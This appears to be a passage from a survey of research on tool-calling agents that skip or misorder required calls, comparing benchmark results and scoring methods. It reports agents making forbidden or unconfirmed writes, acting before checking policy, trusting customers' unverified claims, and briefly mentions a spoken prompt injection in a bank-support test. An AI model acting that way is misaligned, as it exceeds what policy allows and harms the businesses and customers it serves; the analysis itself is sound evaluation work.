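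|---|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent never made the call that an ordering rule refers to | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent met none of several alternatives | 105 | 1% |

The required calls agents skipped most often were nearly all reads. `get_item_details` (615 failures), `check_inventory` (449) and four other functions account for about a third of the 6,349. Many of the forbidden calls were actions agents took without first doing the required reads. For example, agents wrongly called `create_purchase_order` 178 times, which the manual allows only after certain lookups. But some forbidden calls have little to do with dependencies. In the three τ²-bench domains, the most common one was transferring the customer to a human when the agent should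 have handled the request itself (224).

In one shop task, the models that skipped required reads also attempted a forbidden write. A customer wants to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6 looked up the customer's ID and details, the order, both items and the product, found that the order could no longer be changed, and made no write. It passed all five attempts. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it, and each failed all five attempts. Their traces fail the checks for the item lookups and the check that forbids the modification.

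However, skipped reads may not be the whole explanation here. According to the shop's manual, an order's details include its status, so the single lookup that the two smaller models made probably showed that they couldn't modify the order. If so, they also failed to use a result they already had.

### Writing before reading

Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent made a write before any read at all. They report this premature-write rate for five of the models, as a percentage of attempts:

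| Model | Shop | Airline | Telecom | Cabin safety | Sneaky Sasquatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 36B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 38.1 | 29.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 0.0 | 15.5 | 40.6 | 66.3 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.4 | 30.0 | 34.2 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS 21B | 8.4 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 56.5 | 19.1 |

The paper argues that the rate of premature writes separates strong models from weak ones, since Qwen3.6 never wrote before reading in the airline and shop domains and did best in both. But Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also have a rate of zero in the shop domain. A write counts as premature only if no read of any kind came before it, so the measure misses Gemma 4's five failures in the swap task. The number of reads may be more informative. In the shop attempts that passed, Qwen3.6 averaged 4.13 reads, while the other models averaged between 1.84 and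 2.56.

The premature-write rate may also include correct behavior. In one cabin-safety task, a passenger is shouting at the crew, and the checks allow the agent to notify the captain before doing anything else. If the benchmark classes that notification as a write, it would count as premature even though the agent followed the manual.

### Is it 2% or 21%?

Anand and colleagues conclude that their benchmark mainly measures whether agents call the right tools at all, and that pure ordering violations are rare. The 2% covers only cases where the agent made both calls but in the wrong order. If we add cases where the agent never made a call that an ordering rule refers to, the total rises to 2,256 failed checks, or 21%.

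Neither number is exactly the share of failures that involve a dependency. A rule that X must follow Y refers to Y, the prerequisite. A rule that X must precede Y also refers to Y, but here Y is the later call, so an agent that makes X and then stops has left the workflow unfinished without skipping a prerequisite. An agent can also fail some of the rules by making neither call. Many skipped prerequisites are counted in the 58%, because the checks often include a separate requirement for the earlier call.

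The 58% covers different kinds of failure as well. A required call counts as never made if the agent made it with the wrong arguments, so looking up the wrong order record counts the same as looking up none. The category also includes required writes that the agent never reached.

One omission can fail several checks. In the task with the shouting passenger, one check tests whether the agent notifies the captain, and two more test whether it does so before other steps. An agent that never notifies the captain fails all three, while one that does so too late fails one or two.

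The results also depend on which checks the benchmark contains. Some airline tasks check only that the agent looks up the user's details, so no agent can fail them by misordering calls. A better measure of misordering would be how many ordering rules the agent broke, out of those for which it made both calls, but the breakdown doesn't include that figure.

Even so, these agents seem to have skipped required calls far more often than they misordered them. If only a tenth of the 6,349 missing calls were skipped prerequisites, those would still outnumber the 250 ordering violations by more than two to one.

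Yang and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They had a language model sort every failed run of four models into five categories, and "Incorrect Tool Sequence" was the most common for all four. But this label covers missing required reads as well as broken ordering rules, so it includes agents that write without ever doing the required lookup. In *MANTRA*, that failure would mostly count as a missing call. The two papers also count different things, since Yang and colleagues give each failed run one label and use the sequence label only if the agent made every required write and no forbidden call. Both papers describe agents that make changes before looking up what they need. Other classifications have no separate category for order. *Beyond the Leaderboard* lists the seven error types of ToolScan, a 2024 classification, which include too few calls and repeated calls but not misordered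 ones.

The six models tested in *MANTRA* are all small or mid-sized, although the paper calls them frontier agents, and larger models might make a different mix of mistakes. Some evidence suggests that larger models skip steps too. *AgentAbstain* describes a case in which several models, including Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, left out an intermediate step in a chain of calls. Yang and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and identified failure to follow a required order as the main obstacle for the strongest ones. The weakest models more often stopped partway through or made up arguments.

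## Why agents skip or misorder calls

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for skipped and misordered calls. They have tested some by changing one factor and comparing the results. They have only guessed at others from traces of failed runs, which are weaker evidence because a trace records what the agent did but not why.

| Proposed cause | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The model never sees the prerequisite | Experiments that hide functions from the model |
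| The model sees the rule and ignores it | Traces, and one very small experiment |
| The model writes dependent calls before any of them has run | Traces, and experiments with mixed results |
| The chain of calls is long | Comparisons between short and long tasks |
| The user pushes the agent to skip a step | Two test scenarios without a control |
| Training rewards the wrong thing | Experiments on small models |

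### The prerequisite is missing or far away

Function schemas have no field for prerequisites, and most descriptions cover only what the function basically does, so the model's input often omits the rule that one call must come before another. A support agent that hasn't been told that refunds fail on locked accounts will probably try the refund first.

Descriptions are often poor in other ways too. For *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 tools from RapidAPI, a large catalog of APIs, and had to revise many sparse or vague descriptions. One read only "Get price (symbol)" and omitted the function's limit of 50 items per page. They fixed the descriptions before testing any models, so their results don't show how much harm the original ones would have done.

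If there are too many functions to fit in the context, a harness can search for the ones whose descriptions resemble the user's request and show the model only those. In tests with indirectly worded requests, this search found only about half of the functions the tasks needed. Claude 4 chose exactly the right set of functions in 46% of these tasks when it saw every function in the domain, but in only 3% when the harness searched once at the start. When the harness searched again before each step, the score was 47%.

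These tasks consist of independent calls, so the experiment shows only that hiding functions causes skipped calls in general. But prerequisites seem especially likely to be skipped when functions are hidden. For example, a search for functions related to "refund my double payment" is unlikely to return `unlock_account`.

There is less evidence that placing a rule far from the function it applies to makes the rule less effective. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) added unrelated function descriptions to the context, bringing the total to 128. Accuracy with ordinary tool calls fell by only 2.3% on average across 14 models. Unrelated descriptions alone may not affect current models much, but these tasks had no prerequisites that the extra descriptions could have made harder to find.

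### The agent ignores a rule in its prompt

Agents also skip calls that their instructions plainly require. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) introduces WildAGTEval, a benchmark with 86 working functions in seven domains, including smart homes, media and shopping. Its 300 conversations average 4.7 turns and 2.5 calls per turn. To limit the cost, the researchers tested ten models on only 50 of the conversations.

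In one conversation, the user asks the agent to make the bathroom light orange. The prompt requires the agent to check that a device is on before setting its color, and to turn it on if it isn't. The correct calls are `get_user_inventory`, `power_on` and `color_set`. The agents left out `power_on`, and the color change failed.

In conversations that required `power_on`, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning was 68.4% accurate and GPT-OSS-120B was 89.5% accurate. These percentages match 13 and 17 successes out of 19, so the sample was probably small. GPT-OSS-120B did worse than Claude on the benchmark's other difficulties, so a model that is stronger overall doesn't necessarily follow this kind of rule more often.

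WildAGTEval measures how much complications, such as advertisements in API results, reduce agents' accuracy. In its isolated setting, it supplies a correct history up to the call being tested and compares each model with and without one complication. In its cumulative setting, the agent's own earlier calls stay in the history and the complications accumulate. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.0% in the isolated setting and 34.3% in the cumulative one. Neither figure measures the effect of dependencies like `power_on`, because the baseline already includes them.

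It's also unclear why the agents ignored the rule. The prompt contains about 34,000 tokens of API documentation and about 19,000 tokens of guidelines (a token is a word or part of a word), and the rule is in a separate section from the function descriptions. Some of the failures may come from that distance. The rule is also conditional, so an agent that assumes the light is already on has a reason to skip `power_on`, although it should have checked.

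One small experiment suggests that distractions contribute to these errors. The user first asks the agent to set a temperature and later to change a light's brightness, which again requires `power_on`. In one version, the result of the temperature call also included a notice advertising `brightness_adjust`. This notice lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 25.0% to 12.5%, and from 50.0% to 12.5% with extended reasoning. The researchers changed only the notice, so the comparison tests whether it caused the drop. However, all these figures are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight conversations. In that case, the drops amount to one conversation without extended reasoning and three with it.

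### Calls written before any result exists

When a model makes several calls in one response, the harness usually waits until the response is complete before running any of them (*SchemaFill*, 2026), so a later call can't use an earlier one's result.

Models sometimes batch calls that they should make one at a time. In a test by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4 searched for a holiday while the simulated phone's Wi-Fi was off and got a connection error. It then issued calls in parallel, so the outcome depended on which one finished first. It should have turned on the Wi-Fi and waited before searching again.

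A software developer describes a similar problem in an undated article, *Solving Tool-Dependency Failures with Phase-Based Missions*. Models with 14 billion parameters planned a whole job in one response and filled the dependent calls with placeholders or guesses. Sometimes they posted the text of an instruction where the result should have been. Larger models did this less. The developer split each job into phases, gave each phase its own model call, and passed each phase's output to the next. The developer reports that this made the chains stable but gives no counts, and also made other changes, such as removing all tools while the model was composing text.

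If batching were the main problem, models should do much better when they see each result before writing the next call. Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NESTFUL*, a benchmark of more than 1,800 tasks in which at least one call uses another's output. In one task, the model must find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. This takes four calls: `square_area`, `divide` by 2, `divide` by π, and `sqrt`. The model can write all four at once by labelling each call and using the label in place of the result.

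In ReAct, the model makes one call and reads the result before deciding on the next. The win rate is the share of tasks where the calls run and produce the right answer. Compared with writing all the calls at once, ReAct raised the win rate from 43% to 46% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 7% to 30% for Mixtral-8x22B, but lowered it from 16% to 7% for Hammer2.0-7b. The comparison isn't quite fair to ReAct, because only the prompt for writing all the calls at once included a worked example. Still, with three worked examples, DeepSeek-V3 reached 60% while writing every call in advance.

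Seeing results also helped only a little on the dependent chains in TRAJECT-Bench. ReAct raised the share of tasks in which Claude 4 chose exactly the right functions from 81.9% to 82.7%, and Claude 3.7's share from 58.3% to 61.5%.

Patel and colleagues even found cases where writing all the calls in advance worked better. On 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 calls, they compared ordinary tool calls with a single Python script that contained the whole chain. The script raised accuracy from 80.8% to 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 80.8% to 94.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, but lowered it for several other models. The models could write the script in advance because they could calculate the intermediate values themselves.

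Batching probably does most of its harm when a later call needs information that only the service has, such as a `charge_id`, and the model has no label or variable to stand in for it. Small models don't always batch calls, however. *RecToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for product recommendations and similar tasks, found that its small models mostly made one call per round until they ran out of rounds, even when the calls were independent.

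### Longer chains

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail often if a task gives it many chances to make one. The refund graph has eight arrows. Suppose the agent respects each dependency 98% of the time and that its errors are independent. The share of runs without a violation is then:

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

About 15% of runs would contain at least one skipped or misordered call. With 20 dependencies, that share would rise to about 33%.

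The errors may not be independent. If all eight happened in the same runs, 98% of runs would be clean. If no two ever happened in the same run, each would affect a different 2% of runs, leaving 84% clean. The estimate of 85% is therefore close to the worst case, as long as the agent respects each dependency 98% of the time.

That rate may change during a task, because one early mistake can cause others and the agent has more text to keep track of as the task goes on. A violation doesn't always make the task fail, since the agent can often recover when the service rejects a call.

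Accuracy falls as chains get longer. In NESTFUL, the four best models won about 75% of tasks with a single data dependency, but their win rates dropped sharply with two or more. They also did worse when a call needed the outputs of two other calls than when it needed the output of only one. The best overall win rate was 60%, shared by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. *NesTools* (2024) found that every model it examined tended to do worse as the nesting got deeper.

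However, the short and long tasks in NESTFUL also differ in subject. NESTFUL has 1,415 math problems, which average 5.1 calls, and 446 programming tasks, which average 2.1. Comparing tasks with one dependency to tasks with several therefore partly compares programming to math.

Basu and colleagues found that models had trouble assigning labels and passing the right output to the next call in NESTFUL, where many of the failures aren't skipped calls. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 0.98 out of 1 for choosing the right functions but 0.77 for their parameters, and its win rate was only 34.5%. The model mostly chose the right functions but often failed to connect them correctly.

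TRAJECT-Bench, by He and colleagues, has 5,670 requests that need between 3 and more than 10 tools. Its main measure, exact match, requires the model to choose all the right functions and no others. Every model they plotted scored lower as the number of tools grew, with the steepest fall between three and five. Claude 4 and DeepSeek held up fairly well on longer tasks, while scores for o4-mini and Kimi K2 collapsed after seven tools.

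Dependencies may not cause this decline. The results for different lengths compare simple and hard wordings, and only the tasks with independent calls have both. More calls mean more chances to choose a wrong one, even when their order doesn't matter.

When He and colleagues compared independent calls with dependent chains directly, the difference was small:

| Model | Independent calls, direct wording | Independent calls, indirect wording | Dependent chains |
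|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 80.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 32.1% | 82.1% |

Indirect wording lowered Claude 4's score by 40 percentage points, while dependencies lowered it by about 3. Exact match checks only the functions' names, so it can miss errors in the values passed between them. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) also points out that models tested on TRAJECT-Bench mostly have to predict all the calls at once. The benchmark is therefore a better measure of planning than of how an agent behaves once calls start returning results.

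Long tasks may also make the agent lose track of what it has done and what remains. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) argues that agents are more likely to forget a dependency in a long context, because nothing outside the context records it. The paper reports no experiment on this, but a trace from Lu and colleagues is consistent with it. GPT-4 was turning off a phone's low battery mode so that it could turn on the location service, but it called `get_current_location` before turning the service on.

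*From State to Action* (2026) provides experimental evidence by training models to work out the current state of a task explicitly before choosing a call. This helped most on turns with long histories, changes of state or deeper dependencies, and least on parallel calls. The advantage shrank as models got bigger, so larger models seem to do some of this tracking without this training.

### Pressure from the user

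A user may want the agent to skip a step. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VAmoS Bench* with simulated phone calls to a bank's card support agent. The agent can look up customers and cards, change a card's status, request a replacement and update a delivery. Eleven voice agents each went through 100 scenarios three times, for 3,300 phone calls. A language model graded each one from the conversation and the trace.

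The bank's policy requires the agent to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. The service allows a replacement without the offer, so this is a policy dependency. The agents succeeded in 1 of 33 phone calls when the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, and in 13 of 33 when the caller was impatient and tried to skip the offer.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that agents stop following the required order under pressure. That seems plausible, but they don't report the same scenario with a patient caller, so the agents might often have skipped the offer anyway. Each set of 33 phone calls also covers a single scenario, run three times on each of the eleven agents. Six of the agents use GPT-4.1-mini, which therefore accounts for 18 of the 33 calls.

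The agents resisted other kinds of pressure well. They passed all 33 phone calls in which the caller cited a branch manager to try to get around verification, and 32 of 33 in which the caller spoke a prompt injection (an instruction meant to override the agent's own instructions). Overall, they completed 73.4% of adversarial scenarios, compared with 65.8% of simple and 52.2% of complex ones.

So pressure alone doesn't explain the result. The agent may treat an attempt to avoid verification as a sign of fraud, but treat not wanting a freeze as a customer's preference. It may then skip the offer of a freeze because it treats the caller as having already declined. A bank could reasonably want the offer made anyway, but its policy would be clearer if it covered callers who refuse in advance.

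The failures also cluster by scenario. The agents failed every phone call in four scenarios and passed every call in three others. If every call had the average 63% chance of success, it would be nearly impossible for even one scenario to fail 33 times in a row. An agent with 85% clean runs might therefore handle most kinds of request almost perfectly and fail nearly every time on a few, in which case rerunning those few wouldn't help much.

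### Training and scoring on the final result

Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the customer got the correct refund. An agent that makes the right decision without reading the refund policy gets the same reward as one that reads it first, and it makes one fewer call. Training therefore teaches the agent to read the policy first only if skipping it sometimes leads to a wrong decision and a lost reward.

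When a run fails, a single reward at the end also doesn't show which step went wrong. Yue and colleagues give this as a reason to add rewards for intermediate steps. Their method checks whether the agent's plan has the right dependencies and a valid order, and whether the agent carries it out. The agent earns these rewards only to the extent that its final answer is good, so a well-structured plan that leads to a bad answer gets little or no reward.

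The resulting model has 4 billion parameters, and its average success rate on two benchmarks was higher than that of systems based on GPT-4.1. The training also included demonstrations and a new way of organizing calls, so this result alone doesn't show that the rewards caused the higher success rate. But Yue and colleagues report that tests with parts of the method removed support the use of layered rewards.

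*TIER* (2026) isolates the effect of the reward more directly. On NESTFUL, its reward gave 68.4% exact-match accuracy, compared with 47.6% for ToolRL, another reward method. With three worked examples in the prompt, its 8-billion-parameter model reached 75%, compared with 60% for both GPT-4o and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. So better training can fix many errors in chains of dependent calls without a bigger model.

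But this doesn't show that rewarding only the final result was the original problem. *TIER* rewards calls that run correctly without requiring the model to copy one reference sequence. It attributes the poor results of some other models, including xLAM (3% on NESTFUL) and Hammer2.1 (8%), to training that made them imitate such sequences. In the refund example, a reward for copying one sequence would penalize the 37 other valid orders.

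Scoring can hide the same problem from developers. WildAGTEval scores only the calls that directly serve the user's request, not supporting calls such as product searches. Developers who choose models by such scores won't notice skipped lookups.

It isn't clear how much this explains about the leading commercial models, because the experiments used small models that the researchers could train themselves, and companies don't usually publish their full reward systems.

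### What stronger models have fixed

Some recent models handle long chains of simple calls well, but newer models aren't reliably better at this than older ones. On the 52 chain tasks from Patel and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Terra made every required call with the right arguments 98.1% of the time using ordinary tool calls. The much older GPT-4.1 had the same score, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.8%, below the 90.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 5 to 11 points for these models, so the test can't rank them precisely.

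Large batches can still cause omissions. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in tasks with up to 48 independent calls, but it stopped making the calls at all when a task needed more than about 70. It avoided this problem by writing a script, which listed all 100 calls in the largest test.

Harder tasks still expose problems with dependencies. *RecToolBench* examined traces of GPT-5.4 on its fourth level of tasks and found failures in reasoning about dependencies in 54.1% and failures to find the right item in 53.6%, so some traces had both. The classification is a judgment about why the model failed, and the benchmark didn't test whether pointing out the dependencies would have helped.

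Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Last Mile to the Real World* that agents can now reach most tools but often fail to apply them, for example when an argument has to come from an earlier call's output. They put a small language model inside each tool to turn a plain-language request into a correct call. Using Qwen3-8B as the small model, their system completed 2.6 to 3.8 times as many of 50 real-world tasks as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the systems had access to the same functions, so the larger models must have failed many of these tasks because of how they used them.

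The same team also tested newer models on 46 other tasks, such as publishing web pages and reading invoices. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each working in its maker's own coding harness, completed 9 tasks each. When connected to the team's platform, they completed 39 and 35 respectively. This comparison is weaker evidence about dependencies, because the platform also gave the agents ready-made actions that they may not have had without it.

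## How often agents fail in realistic tasks

How often an agent fails depends partly on what the test counts as a failure. In each of these three traces of the refund, the agent refunds the right charge and notifies the customer:

| Trace | Right final state | Matches the reference sequence | Any valid order | No invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, G, D, E, F | pass | fail | pass | pass |
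| A, B, C, D, E (rejected), G, E, F | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| A, B, D, G, E, F (never reads the policy) | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The reference sequence is A, B, C, D, G, E, F. This agent passes every run when scored by the final state, but none when scored against the reference sequence. It passes two of three runs under each of the other two methods, but the run it fails is different for each.

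### Four ways to score a run

τ-bench scores the final state. For this to work, Yao and colleagues write each simulated customer's instructions so that only one outcome fits both the customer's wishes and the policy.

Comparing the calls with one reference sequence is simpler, because the tester doesn't need working services. But an agent may score low only because it chose another of the refund's 38 valid orderings.

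In ToolSandbox, Lu and colleagues accept any valid order of a task's milestones. The score is the average similarity between the milestones and the steps that match them best, from 0 to 1. Some tasks also have "minefields", events that must not happen, and a run that triggers one scores 0. A rejected call doesn't lower the score if the agent makes the right call later.

The fourth method checks whether the agent ever made a call that couldn't run. Rezaeian and colleagues do this without using a language model as a judge. Their program replays the agent's calls from the task's starting state and stops at the first one that can't run.

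### Where a run first goes wrong

From this replay, Rezaeian and colleagues calculate three main measures:

- The first-error depth is the position of the first invalid call. If all T calls in a run are valid, it is T + 1.
- The share of fully executable runs is the share with no invalid call at all.
- The recovery rate is the share of runs with an invalid call in which the agent still completes the task.

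In one example, a user asks the agent to remove a contact from a phone. The agent first passes the contact's phone number where the function needs the contact's stored identifier, and the function call is rejected. The agent then searches for the contact by phone number, gets the identifier and removes the contact. The first-error depth is 1 and the run isn't fully executable, but the agent completes the task. Searching first would have avoided the error and saved a function call.

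The measures are connected by a simple formula. If q is the share of fully executable runs, s the success rate among those runs, and r the recovery rate, then:

success rate = q × s + (1 − q) × r

A high success rate can come from agents that rarely make invalid calls or from agents that make many and then correct them. The difference matters more for calls that write data than for calls that only read it, because an agent may have already made other changes before a call fails.

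Rezaeian and colleagues measured this on three benchmarks. They took 200 tasks from the multi-turn part of BFCL v3 (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard), 200 from ToolSandbox, and all 164 standard airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. These are the results for a plain ReAct agent:

| Model | BFCL v3: runs with an invalid call | BFCL v3: success | ToolSandbox: runs with an invalid call | ToolSandbox: success | Airline and retail: runs with an invalid call | Airline and retail: success |
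|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 61% | 26% | 59% | 5% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 52% | 28% | 49% | 16% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63% | 27% | 51% | 38% | 48% | 18% |

GPT-5.4 made an invalid call in 61 of the 200 runs on BFCL and 52 of the 200 on ToolSandbox. It recovered in none of those BFCL runs and in 27% of those ToolSandbox runs. Agents that followed a plan written in advance often recovered on BFCL, so recovery is possible there.

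The paper also reports how much of each run came before the first invalid call, counting a fully executable run as 100%. GPT-5.4 averaged 83% on both benchmarks, which implies that in its runs with an invalid call, the first one came on average a little under halfway through on BFCL and about a third of the way through on ToolSandbox.

Invalid calls explain few of GPT-5.4's failures on the airline and retail tasks. Only 9 of its 164 runs there contained an invalid call, but its success rate was lower than on the other two benchmarks. By the formula above, it completed only about 44% of the runs in which every call was valid, compared with about 88% on BFCL and 70% on ToolSandbox.

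This probably happens because the services accept many calls that break the rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an inexpensive agent on the airline domain of τ²-bench. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong without any function returning an error. For example, an agent might cancel a booking when the policy forbids it. Counting only rejected calls would miss these failures.

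*LeanGuard* (2026) classifies calls that break the policy on τ²-bench. One category covers calls that the current state allows but that lack a required earlier event, such as cancelling a flight before looking up its details. The most common category was missing authorization, and more than half of those calls were writes that the customer hadn't confirmed. Confirmation is also a prerequisite, but it comes in a message, so checking only the agent's calls won't show that it's missing.

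### When an invalid call is reasonable

An invalid call isn't always a mistake by the agent. Some ToolSandbox tasks have a "state dependency", such as sending a text message while cellular service is off, and Lu and colleagues say that agents can discover these dependencies only through trial and error. An agent that gets the error, changes the setting and tries again has done what the task expects, but its run isn't fully executable. The design of the tasks may therefore explain some of GPT-5.4's 52 runs with an invalid call.

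The original 2024 results are average similarity scores, which aren't comparable to success rates. On state dependency tasks, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 84.5 out of 100, GPT-4o 84.0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 82.6. The larger Claude 3 Opus scored 74.5 and GPT-4 69.2. Lu and colleagues attribute the larger models' lower scores to their tendency to make dependent calls in parallel. Models also failed to keep track of unresolved problems when one setting depended on another, and repeated the same errors.

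These models are now old, and newer results suggest the pattern may not have lasted. GPT-5.4 made the fewest invalid calls of the three models Rezaeian and colleagues tested, although they measured all of ToolSandbox's supported task types together.

### Succeeding every time

A support agent will get similar requests again and again, so it matters whether it succeeds consistently. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n tries at a task and succeeds in c of them, the estimate for that task is:

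pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. With three successes in four tries, pass^1 is 75% and pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single try. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, the chance of completing a task on all eight tries, was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so it must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and much less often on others.

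Newer models do better. Cao and colleagues measured a pass^4 of 58% for GPT-5 on the retail tasks and 44% on the airline tasks. But these figures include successes in which the agent broke one of their six requirements. Excluding those successes, pass^4 for GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 ranged from 2% to 24% across the two domains. They also found flaws in the benchmark, such as contradictory scoring and simulated customers whose mistakes led to accidental successes.

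Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, tested GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench with four tries per task. They separate tasks in which the agent must refuse a forbidden change from tasks in which it must make a permitted change and meet its prerequisites. For the plain ReAct agent, the results were:

| Domain | Success on one try | All four tries | One try, must refuse | One try, must make a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
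| Airline | 64.0% | 46.0% | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Retail | 80.0% | 59.6% | 92.9% | 79.2% |
| Telecom | 38.4% | 19.3% | 72.1% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.4 was better at refusing than at making changes in all three domains. It succeeded in all four tries on only 4.2% of the telecom tasks that required a change. An agent that stops too early will sometimes pass a refusal task by accident, so the better results on refusals may not be due to a better understanding of the rules in those cases.

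Telecom is also the domain where order matters most. Its agents troubleshoot by diagnosing a fault, telling the customer what to do and then verifying the result. In Kang and colleagues' analysis, requirements to follow a procedure in a certain order make up 54.0% of the telecom policy, 4.7% of the airline policy and 3.6% of the retail policy. This fits the idea that ordered procedures are hard for agents, but telecom agents also have to get customers to operate their own phones, which could lower the success rate regardless of order.

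### The right result without the check

An agent can also skip a policy check and still reach the correct result by luck. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) look for such runs. In one of their examples, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent should look up the booking time but takes the customer's word for it. If the customer is telling the truth, the database still ends up in the correct state.

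The method has three steps:

1. Before the test, a language model translates the written policy into a piece of code for each write, which checks whether the policy allows it. For a cancellation, the code looks up the reservation and compares its booking time with the current time.
2. After a run, a program goes through the agent's writes and replays the matching code to find out which information each decision required.
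3. The program then searches the earlier part of the trace for a read that returned that information. Any suitable function counts, so the agent could have looked up the one reservation or listed all the customer's reservations with their details. If there is no such read, the write is a near-miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 chat, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B) four times on each of the 50 airline tasks in a corrected version of τ²-bench. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of runs with writes contained a near-miss even though the final state was correct. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the best version of the automated search matched all of those labels.

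This measure is narrower than the one Cao and colleagues used, which partly explains its lower rates. It leaves out missing confirmations and false statements to the customer, and it doesn't test whether the agent used what it read.

The harm from a near-miss depends on how honest the customers are. In another example, a patient booking a clinic appointment says they are a Gold member, which affects the price. Nearly all agents accepted this without looking up the membership. The clinic loses nothing if every patient is honest, but it could lose a lot of money once patients learn that the agent doesn't check.

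### Acting before the evidence is complete

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six areas: customer service, engineering, law and finance, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. In one illustration, similar to the refund example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge and then notify the customer, but first it must establish which charge is the duplicate, whether the rules allow a refund, and how much to pay.

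The cases follow five protocols. An "action" here is a write:

| Protocol | What the agent must do | Cases | Success across the ten model and harness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static judgment | judge a proposed action from the evidence supplied | 86 | 78–98% |
| No action | investigate, then correctly leave things as they are | 175 | 34–73% |
| Single action | establish the evidence, then take one correct action | 131 | 31–61% |
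| Linear workflow | take at least two actions in a fixed chain | 132 | 12–65% |
| Graph-shaped workflow | take several actions in any order that follows the dependencies | 132 | 34–66% |

A program records each fact the agent has established and its source. Reading that charge C1 is for $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of charge C2, even if the two amounts are the same. If a refund returns the identifier R42, the notice has to use R42. The agent never sees the list of facts it must establish.

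Lin and colleagues ran each model in its own maker's harness and in Inspect, a shared harness with a ReAct agent. They ran every case three times. The last two columns cover only the single-action cases:

| Model | Harness | Single action | Linear workflow | Graph-shaped workflow | Acted too early | Success once evidence was complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 60.3% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
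| Claude Opus 5 | Inspect | 54.2% | 59.1% | 61.4% | 43.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 52.7% | 58.3% | 64.4% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Inspect | 47.3% | 55.3% | 60.6% | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 61.1% | 65.2% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Inspect | 49.6% | 56.8% | 50.8% | 39.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen Code | 58.8% | 59.8% | 53.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
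| Qwen3.8-Flash | Inspect | 60.3% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 37.0% | 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | ZCode | 32.1% | 12.1% | 34.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Inspect | 31.3% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 46.3% | 93.2% |

Agents "acted too early" in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they attempted an action, meaning that they made their first attempt before completing the required investigation. When they acted after completing it, they succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten pairs.

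More actions didn't make the tasks much harder for most models. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did about as well on linear workflows as on single actions, and slightly better on graph-shaped workflows, which average 3.8 actions. All three types of task required a similar amount of evidence, averaging about 6 to 7 required reads per case. For these models, gathering the evidence seems to be a bigger problem than putting the actions in order.

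The last column covers only cases in which agents completed their investigation, which they probably do more often in easier ones. Agents forced to complete it in every case might therefore succeed less than 97% of the time.

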